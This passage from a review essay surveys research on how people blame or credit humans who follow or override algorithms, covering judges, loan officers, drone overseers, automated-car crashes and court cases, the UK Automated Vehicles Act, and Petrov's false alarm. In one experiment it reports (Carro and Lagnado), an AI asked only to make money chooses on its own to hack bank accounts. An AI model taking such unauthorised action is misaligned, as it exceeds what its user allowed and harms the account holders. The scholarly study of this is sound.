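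In the second study, blame for a judge who rejected the algorithm varied with how much participants trusted experts. Those with the most trust blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those with the least. Rejecting the algorithm drew more blame than deciding alone only among participants with the highest levels of trust, who were a minority of the sample. Less trusting participants apparently thought that the judge was entitled to ignore the algorithm. Surden's prediction may describe the reactions of lawyers and officials better than those of the general public.

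Ozer and colleagues also examined why following the algorithm's advice did not help judges. Participants who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and people who said this assigned more blame. This view statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame after agreement, but the total extra blame was less than 3 points out of 100 in the second study. In written comments, participants stressed that judges must decide for themselves because "they hold the office", and they saw following the algorithm as abdicating that responsibility. The explanation is plausible, but Ozer and colleagues call the result not very robust.

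As in the experiments on doctors, every override in the scenarios was a mistake, and no participant rated a judge who imprisoned a harmless person against the algorithm's advice. The wording of the no-advice version also differed somewhat from the others, and small changes in how a scenario presents advice could shift ratings by as much as the measured effects.

### A loan officer paired with an AI

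In an office, it is often unclear afterwards who contributed what to a decision. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments on this situation with 1,801 English-speaking adults. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank or other lender. The first member was always human, and the second was either a human or an AI system. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider, from 0 (all on the second member) to 100 (all on the first). In some experiments they imagined being the first member, and in others they judged someone else.

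| The mistake | Who the participant judged | Share with a human colleague | Share with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Self | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Another employee | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans that clients could not repay (study 3) | Self | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |
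| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Self | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one. (The 14 comes from the average of 65.6 that the paper also gives for falsified finances with an AI.) The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. People judged themselves less harshly than others, as usual, but they still took on more responsibility when their partner was an AI.

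Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by *perceived autonomy*, meaning how free an observer thinks each party was to choose. People see an AI as bound by instructions and guardrails that others have set, so they infer that the human had the discretion to question or change the result. In the second experiment, participants also rated how autonomous the two members were, giving the human about 70 points out of 100 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points of responsibility, averaged over both kinds of mistake. The results did not support two other explanations. Participants paired with an AI did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth. They did think the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

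The researchers did not preregister any of the four experiments, so readers cannot check whether they chose the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. They did publish the data and code, and the effect appeared in all four experiments, though only narrowly in the first. The evidence that autonomy causes the effect is weaker, because the researchers measured autonomy but did not vary it. People might describe the human as more free because they already hold the human responsible.

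Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied whether a user or an AI chose to have the AI hack into bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to hack, participants put the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. An employee who supervises software that picks its own methods may therefore be blamed less than the loan officer. Participants still blamed the AI less than a human who made the same choice. In a further experiment, an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack. Participants put that human's blame at 94, 20 points above the AI's.

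The lending experiments show more about how people divide blame than about how much they assign in total. Participants used a slider, so every point taken off the AI went to the employee, whereas participants who judged the drunk-driving case could blame the judge and the algorithm separately, and did. The slider also left out the bank, which owned the system and had put the employee and the AI together. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had released the AI without security tests, participants blamed the user less but hardly changed their view of the AI. This hints that people may blame an operator less when someone higher up, such as the bank, is visibly at fault, although a developer is not quite the same as an employer.

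*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) found that people's trust depended mostly on how well the human expert performed, and did not shift in the AI's favour even when the AI visibly caught and corrected the expert's errors. The paper infers that responsibility also stays with the expert. This is reasonable but indirect, since people can trust someone less without holding them responsible.

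### Paying to punish someone for ignoring advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran a preregistered experiment on selfishness rather than error, in which punishing someone cost money, unlike assigning blame in a questionnaire. They asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) for themselves and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by another participant, to choose the selfish or the generous option. A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what each kind of decision-maker had been advised and had done. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker.

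Punishers spent an average of 5.4 points on people who had been selfish without any advice, 4.3 on those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 on those who had been selfish against generous advice. Following advice therefore gave people some protection and defying it increased their punishment, as Surden would expect. But it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. Punishers spent 4.33 points on selfish people who had followed the AI and 4.35 on those who had followed a human.

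Participants also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they assigned 38 per cent of the responsibility to a human adviser and 36 per cent to an AI adviser. The lending experiments also found that the person keeps more of the responsibility when the partner is an AI, but the gap there was 7 to 14 points. The 2-point gap here had no effect on what people would pay to punish. Some of the responsibility that people assign in questionnaires may never have consequences for the person who receives it.

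Participants punished even generous people slightly more if they had ignored advice. They spent about 2.2 points punishing those who had rejected selfish advice and shared their money, against 1.9 on those who had shared without any advice. The difference is tiny, but the people punished more had resisted bad advice and done the right thing. Leib and colleagues show that people who ignore advice are punished much more when they also behave badly, so participants were not simply enforcing obedience.

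The protection that selfish advice gave people who followed it may not extend to officials. Participants knew which option the adviser had urged, and someone who was talked into being selfish seems less selfish than someone who thought of it alone. A judge who follows a mistaken algorithm can't blame the mistake on temptation and has a duty to check the algorithm's advice. Courts have punished professionals who failed to check, and Leib and colleagues cite fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI-generated advice.

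### How responsible the overseers feel

People who oversee an algorithm may see their position differently from those who judge it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch videos of an autonomous delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group. In the last round every action led to a crash, so everyone had experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

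Participants with only one available action felt clearly less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to causing it and had understood less of what was going on. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The feeling of responsibility dropped when the last real choice disappeared, rather than fading gradually as the system took options away. People with one action could still refuse it, but hardly anyone in any group rejected all the actions (under 2 per cent of decisions), probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

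Participants in an experiment by Faas and colleagues still felt responsible when they had two options, which a system owner could read as permission to cut an operator's options to two. Faas and colleagues warn against leaving people a pseudo-choice, an option that exists only so that they appear to be in control. The second option in the experiment was the next best action, but an organisation could offer a useless one. Limiting options is also hard to justify on safety grounds, because participants chose better only when one action remained. By then they no longer felt responsible, and they added little that the software could not do alone.

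The result fits the idea of perceived autonomy, and this time the researchers controlled how much freedom people had. The loan officers in the bank scenarios seemed free to question the AI and were held more responsible, while overseers with only one button felt less responsible. But the drone study measured only the overseers' own feelings, not whether outsiders would excuse them. Someone who reviews decisions in name only could feel blameless and still be blamed if observers assume, as they did with the loan officers, that the person had some discretion.

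### Why a doctor who disagrees fares worse than a judge

In both the radiology and the drunk-driving experiments, people were blamed only slightly less, if at all, when an algorithm had made the same mistake. The results differed for people who rejected an algorithm that turned out to be right. Many more jurors sided against radiologists who did this than against those who had used no AI, whereas the judge was blamed only slightly more, if at all.

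Part of the gap arises because the jurors gave yes-or-no verdicts, while the judge scenario measured blame with ratings. When opinion is evenly divided, a small shift can change many verdicts, so an effect looks larger in verdicts than in average ratings. But this cannot explain the whole gap. If jurors' opinions follow a bell curve, a correct AI finding moved them against the radiologist by about 0.45 standard deviations for the brain bleed and 0.4 for the cancer, while no version of the judge scenario moved blame by more than 0.28.

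The kind of question the algorithm answered probably matters more. A radiologist who dismisses a correct software flag for a bleed has made an error, because the flag shows that the bleed was visible on the scan, which is close to what the jury has to decide. A judge who rejects a recommendation of prison has used the discretion that comes with the office. The recommendation does not show that the judge could have known what the driver would do, and it assumes a level of acceptable risk, which many people think the judge should set. Ozer and colleagues point to earlier research in which the public wanted experts to help decide how to carry out a policy, not what the policy should be.

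The chemotherapy experiments fit this explanation less well. A dose is also a recommendation, and participants still rated doctors lower for rejecting the standard one, but those doctors were also departing from normal care. Trust may also play a part. If people trust diagnostic software more than sentencing software, the split over experts in the second judge study suggests they would judge the doctor more harshly. No experiment has yet compared the two professions directly. A useful one would give the judge an algorithm that reports an overlooked fact, such as an earlier conviction, and give the doctor one that advises on a trade-off, such as whether to operate on a frail patient.

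If blame depends on the kind of question being decided, many officials are closer to the radiologist than to the judge. A tax auditor or benefits officer who dismisses a correct fraud alert has usually missed something in the file, and could not easily defend the mistake as an exercise of discretion.

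## Drivers and operators who hold a manual override

Judges and loan officers receive advice and then decide what to do with it. But a partly automated car is already acting, and the person supervising it has to notice when it is about to go wrong. Doing nothing then becomes a decision, and the person may have only seconds to intervene.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can end up protecting the machine in the same way. When the system fails, blame falls on the nearest operator, who had limited control over it, and the technology keeps its reputation. Her main evidence is how official reports and newspapers described two accidents.

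On 28 March 1979, workers clearing a clogged pipe at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away, and the backup supply could not get through because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, overriding the automatic safety system, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

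Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission that investigated it described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish points to managers' earlier decisions. They had chosen not to shut the reactor down, although the clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

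The second accident was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers stopped preventing manoeuvres that would stall the aircraft. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed the warning systems and the crew's training among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft.

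The operators at Three Mile Island overrode a safety system that was working, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft after the autopilot returned control to them. Elish accepts that these were real errors but argues that both crews were blamed out of proportion to the control they had. Headlines alone can't establish that. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, calls the evidence anecdotal and adds that it reveals little about how people with no stake in the system, such as jurors, assign blame.

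Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation while displaying an error that implied it had not. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Operators are more exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public and they had some sign of trouble.

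### How a power to intervene turns into blame

Engineers automate the routine part of a task and leave the human to deal with whatever the machine cannot handle. Rules then make the human responsible for the whole task. American aviation regulations, for example, make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. Elish explains that, for certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A handover that meets this standard is therefore not classed as a machine failure, even if it comes at the worst possible moment.

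Hours of uneventful supervision wear down a person's attention and skill. When the machine reaches its limits, conditions are usually difficult and time is short. A car at 62 miles per hour covers about 28 metres each second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake travels more than 80 metres before the car begins to slow. Afterwards, people can easily imagine the driver braking in time, but find it harder to picture how an hour of watching had affected the driver's attention.

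*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) tested that last step by varying whether an override existed. In one scenario, which Dinerstein (2024) describes in *The Illusion of Control*, 136 Norwegians read about someone who bought a fully autonomous car in 2035, when such cars were safer than human drivers. The car swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the other half read that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use.

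Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They also held the manufacturer less liable, but still more liable than the owner. The same pattern appeared with a surgical robot that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI that missed a cancer on an X-ray, and a stock-picking program that put a widow's savings into one company hours before it went bankrupt.

In a further experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. Those who learned that the car had a manual mode saw the human as a greater cause of the accident and thought more about what that person could have done differently. Both reactions were associated with more blame. Participants still blamed the human when they had read that the AI made fewer mistakes than people do. This looks like outcome bias, since leaving such an AI in charge is the sensible choice.

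People want a manual override even though having one makes others blame them more after a crash. When 97 Americans chose between two autonomous cars that were otherwise identical, most preferred the one with a manual mode, although it cost 10 per cent more and the car drove better than they would. Manufacturers also have a reason to fit an override, whether or not anyone could use it in time, because it draws blame to the driver. Organisations that automate office decisions can benefit in the same way.

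### When the car and the driver both miss the danger

Most cars now sold with automation require the driver to watch the road as a backup for the machine, whereas a person in a fully autonomous car has no such duty. Awad and Levine (2020) compared blame for humans and machines in cars where one drives and the other is supposed to correct mistakes. In what they call a missed intervention, both make an error: the first driver heads for a pedestrian, the second fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

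| Version of the missed intervention | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Short description (study 1) | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short description, repeated (study 2) | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between killing one person and killing five (study 3) | 389 | 3.6 |
| Realistic newspaper article (study 4) | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative sample (study 5) | 2,000 | 2.6 |

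People blamed the human more in every study, but the size of the difference varied widely. It was smallest, under 3 points, in the best sample of the American public. The bias seems to be real, since it appeared in 33 of the 40 demographic groups in that sample, but it is probably weaker among ordinary people than in the two early studies.

Having the last chance to prevent the death did not reliably increase blame. In the second study, the standby driver, whether human or machine, scored almost 7 points lower on blame than the main driver. In the other studies, being the main or standby driver made little difference. Whether a human shared the controls mattered more. A machine that did the main driving scored 68 when its standby was another machine and 57 when its standby was a human, though it made the same mistake in both cases.

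Both drivers in these studies could have prevented the death. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people excuse a driver who was in no state to respond. The researchers assigned each of 250 people to one of five stories. In each story, the car had driven itself well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over at once. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. One driver had been watching the road throughout, while the others had been choosing a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

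Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control. They rated distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower, out of 100, than the attentive driver's. Yet they assigned distracted drivers about 10 points more responsibility, and it made no significant difference whether those drivers had turned to the news or drifted off. In the researchers' statistical model, the car received about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Responsibility did not shift to the car or the manufacturer as the driver became less able to act.

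Many participants justified this by saying that the driver had chosen to use such a car and knew that it required supervision. That is a reasonable argument for blaming a driver who starts reading the news, but a weaker one for blaming a driver whose mind wanders, because monotonous supervision makes minds wander and even trained pilots find it hard to stay attentive. Beckers and colleagues had not told participants about this research, and most participants rarely or never drove a car of this kind, so they may have been picturing an inattentive driver in an ordinary car, for whom the blame would be fair.

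The duty to supervise probably also explains why Beckers's participants blamed the driver most, while Arnestad's, who were judging a car owner who had only declined to drive, held the manufacturer more liable.

Avery tested handovers directly and found an even larger imbalance. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read sixteen accident reports in which an AI had told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how hard the situation was and how much time passed between the handover and the crash. On a scale from 0 (definitely the human's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. The averages were similar when the AI was replaced with its developers (12.5) or the company that built it (15.4). When Avery asked another 35 people about blame, legal liability and several kinds of causation, they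 gave much the same answers to all of them.

These samples are small, and in some of the reports the human had been driving for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the human is not clearly a bias. The driving study also had no version in which one human handed over to another, so it cannot show that people were reacting to the machine. A second study, about bail, compared an AI adviser with a human expert. The adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black man charged with assault, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge followed the advice, the man stayed in jail because he could not pay, and the charges were later dismissed. When the adviser was human, 65 participants divided the fault almost evenly between adviser and judge, at 46.8 on a scale where lower numbers put more of it on the judge. When the adviser was an AI, another 65 participants put the fault at 37.6.

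Participants also thought the AI had much less moral capacity than either human, and they tended to assign more fault to those they thought had more of that capacity. Avery suggests that people look for a wrongdoer before they decide who caused the harm, and a machine cannot do wrong in that sense. Nyilasy and colleagues instead used perceived autonomy to explain their loan-officer results, and neither explanation is settled.

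Avery's last study suggests that the imbalance can be corrected. Forty participants read the bail case as before and averaged 38.3. Forty others first read that research shows handovers put the person taking over at a disadvantage, and averaged 49.4, an almost equal split. The text was deliberately one-sided, and in a trial opposing counsel would answer it. Still, jurors may blame operators partly because nobody has told them how badly people perform on standby.

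### Tempe and Key Largo

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat at the wheel to monitor the system. Elish describes the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Uber's software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever the software was driving, it also disabled the manufacturer's braking system, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

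Video released within days showed the safety driver looking down. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019, and a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

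The driver in the fatal Uber crash is often cited as the standard example of a moral crumple zone, but she fits the term imperfectly because the NTSB's final report concluded that she had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The report also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against drivers' complacency. Uber's part in the death was at least as well documented as hers. But criminal liability depends on one person's culpable act, and she had been filmed, whereas the decision about the brakes came from Uber's engineering process.

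A civil jury can divide the fault for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

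In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and put most of the blame on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award against Tesla down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers feared future juries would blame them even when drivers act recklessly.

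Awad and Levine had predicted that juries would tend to absolve the manufacturer when the driver had also made a mistake. The Benavides jury did so only in part, assigning Tesla 33 per cent of the blame. That is about twice the 15 points that Avery's participants gave the company, though a verdict and a questionnaire are hard to compare. One likely reason for the difference is that the jurors learned more than newspaper readers, who usually know only what the driver did. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, stresses that the jurors saw internal evidence from Tesla and could compare how the company had marketed Autopilot with what the system did.

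Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so the limit would be about $128 million.

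In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business interests, objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and a company could behave very badly even when someone else is mostly at fault. The foundation therefore also has to show that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and it makes that argument too.

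### Overriding wrongly

The safety driver in Tempe failed to override a machine that was making a mistake. A driver can also cause a crash by taking over from a machine that was driving safely, which Awad and Levine call a bad intervention. In their scenario, the first driver is on a course that would harm nobody, and the second takes control and steers into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver that made the error about 64 points more than the other driver in the first study and 58 points more in the second. It made no reliable difference whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine.

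Wrong overrides also seem to attract more blame than missed ones. Awad and Levine's published regression figures imply scores of about 76 in the first study and 68 in the second for a human standby who failed to act, and about 85 and 82 for one who took over and killed someone. The researchers did not test this comparison, but it makes sense because someone who overrides wrongly has nobody to share the fault with, and the machine that had been driving correctly scored only about 20.

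On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. The 44-year-old driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system than Autopilot that still leaves the driver fully responsible. Preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) show that he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour on a street with a 30 mph limit when it went straight at a junction where it had to turn. Texas authorities charged the driver with manslaughter.

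If the preliminary data are right, this driver did not absorb blame for a machine's mistake in the way Elish describes. He could still be less culpable than the speed suggests, because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness and the NTSB has not yet established why he pressed the accelerator. A driver who presses it by mistake while trying to brake has also wrongly overridden the car, but has not been reckless.

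Even an accurate record of an override doesn't prove that the driver meant to take over, because a driver can override a car by pressing the accelerator without deciding to. Tesla has maintained that McGee had his foot on the accelerator in the Key Largo crash, which overrode Autopilot and meant that he alone was driving. The plaintiffs argued that the system should have warned him and braked.

### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

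Beckers and colleagues mention that law reformers in the United Kingdom had recommended protecting users of automated vehicles from penalties. Parliament adopted the idea in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The Act calls a person who sits within reach of the controls but is not using them the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised car is driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company that obtained the authorisation, and can fine it or withdraw its permission to operate.

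This reverses the usual arrangement, in which whoever has the controls must watch the road. To be authorised, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. It may still issue what the Act calls a transition demand, which requires the person to take over, but it must give them enough time to do so and deal with the situation safely if they don't respond. If the drivers in Beckers's stories had been using such a car, a sudden demand to take over would have been a fault in the car.

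The immunity ends when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, or when the person takes the wheel and becomes the driver again, with a driver's liability for what follows. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive throughout and cannot be drunk, for example. They also keep duties other than driving, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The immunity covers offences and penalties but not compensation. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

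The Act's most important limit is that it does not protect anyone who is supposed to be supervising. It would not have helped any of the three American drivers, because McGee and the driver in Katy were using driver assistance, and the safety driver in Tempe was there to monitor a car that Uber did not yet trust. The Act deals with systems like theirs indirectly, by making it an offence to market a car that is not authorised to drive itself in a way that would lead drivers to believe it can. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet applied the immunity to a fatal crash.

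A statute also can't control whom the public blames. A car with a user-in-charge has a manual mode by definition, and Arnestad's participants condemned the owner of a car with a manual mode more than the owner of a car without one, even though nobody had asked the owner to watch the road. A British user-in-charge who sees a child ahead, trusts the car and does nothing would be safe from prosecution for how the car was driven, but the child's family or the newspapers might still blame them.

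## Why a correct override earns little credit

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is probably the best-known person to have rejected a machine's warning and been right. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, a satellite network for detecting American missile launches. The system showed one missile leaving the United States and then up to four more. Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he reported them as a false alarm instead.

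He later gave several reasons. He expected any American attack to be all-out, so five missiles made little sense. The system was new and he did not fully trust it. The warning had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast, and ground radar still showed nothing several minutes later. Even so, he said in 2013 that he had never been sure. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the alarm.

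Petrov's commander, Yuri Votintsev, praised him and, by Petrov's account, promised him a reward that never came. Petrov instead received a reprimand for not describing the incident in the war diary. He believed his superiors could not reward him without punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. The military moved him to a less sensitive post and he retired early, though he said nobody forced him out. The public learned of the incident in 1998 from Votintsev's memoirs. A citizens' association gave Petrov $1,000 in 2004, he won a German peace prize worth €25,000 in 2013, and his daughter collected a $50,000 award in 2018, the year after he died.

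Petrov's case is exceptional because events proved him right almost at once. Nothing he did could change whether missiles were already in the air, and an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. An override is easiest to prove right when the machine's output concerns something the operator's decision cannot affect, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. It is hardest when the decision itself makes the answer impossible to observe, as when someone is detained and no one can see what they would have done if released.

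We can know that Petrov was right and still not know how much credit he deserves. The nuclear scholar Pavel Podvig argues that at least three more layers of assessment were above Petrov's command centre, and that the Soviet Union would have retaliated only after nuclear explosions on its territory. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy, thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have launched. If Podvig is right, Petrov made a good decision that probably did not prevent a war.

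### Corrections at a child-welfare hotline

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also rejected a faulty system's output, but nobody could have recognised the fault at the time. These staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 by how likely a child is to later enter care or be the subject of another call. When the score for entering care is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation as mandatory, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to close the call.

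A software fault then gave the tool wrong information about some families, often a zero where the records showed a different value. Most of the resulting errors in the scores were small, but some were large enough to add or remove a mandatory label. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

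Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it had labelled by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When social workers visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

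De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff managed this because they could still look up a family's history in the county's data system, where the information was correct. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. They apparently noticed that some scores did not fit the families they were reading about, but did not realise that the software was faulty.

Each of these decisions looked like an ordinary disagreement with the tool. Researchers could recognise them as corrections only because they had both the displayed scores and the right ones, and even then they could not single out any worker. Staff closed 34 per cent of all the calls labelled mandatory and 43 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones, but nobody can tell which closures account for the difference. The "right" score is also only what the tool would have shown with correct data, so it could still be wrong about the child.

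Petrov's explanation for why he wasn't rewarded may apply to other organisations, because an employer that praises staff for catching an error has to admit the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that such faults are common but that organisations seldom disclose them, and they commend the county for disclosing its own. Other employees have presumably corrected faulty systems without anyone, including themselves, finding out.

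### Credit, effort and luck

Some philosophers think people who work with machines would get less credit even if everyone could see the results. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation creates *achievement gaps*, where work produces something valuable but no worker can claim it as an achievement. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far it was due to the person rather than luck, how much effort or training it took, and how freely the person chose to do it. Automation tends to weaken all of these except the last. For example, when software plans a warehouse worker's route for collecting goods, the worker no longer has to work it out.

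This account explains why people earn little credit for following a correct recommendation, but not why they earn little for overriding a wrong one. An operator who overrides has to think independently and changes the result, so a correct override should count as a greater achievement than following the machine's recommendation. Luck is the only condition that could count against the operator, since a single success might have been a guess. Petrov's reasons make a guess less likely in his case, but many operators leave no record of their reasons.

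The achievement gap is a philosophical argument, not a measured effect, and other philosophers have challenged it. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that automation may cause such gaps from the strong claim that people lose opportunities for achievement on balance. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* accepts that automation may make work less meaningful but argues that the idea of a gap depends on several conceptual ambiguities.

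In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues made a related argument about AI that writes text. People can deserve blame for a bad result just for being careless, but they deserve credit for a good one only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. AI reduces the effort without removing the duty to be careful, so its users can be blamed as much as before but deserve less credit.

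Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore between July and September 2023 for *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. Participants read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. In different versions of the story, Robin wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's own writing. The post turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

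| Country | Change in credit when Robin used a standard model | Change in blame when Robin used a standard model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| Britain | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

The table leaves out Singapore because a programming error spoiled the comparison with writing unaided. In the other three countries, Robin got less credit for writing with a standard model than for writing unaided, but not significantly less blame, as the theory predicts. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI. When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, credit was not significantly lower than for writing without AI, perhaps because people counted the effort Robin had put into that earlier writing.

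Robin handed a task to an AI and barely checked the result, which is almost the opposite of an override. Results from Leib and colleagues also suggest that the asymmetry does not apply to every kind of AI assistance. When someone followed an AI's advice to give money to charity, participants assigned 35 per cent of the responsibility to the AI, almost the same as for selfish advice, so the person kept about the same share for good behaviour as for bad. This fits the theory's reasoning about effort, because giving up money is a sacrifice whoever suggests it, but it shows that taking an AI's advice does not always reduce the credit people get.

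None of these experiments asked how much credit someone deserves for correctly rejecting an algorithm. For overrides, the credit-blame asymmetry is still an argument.

### Most measured overrides made things worse

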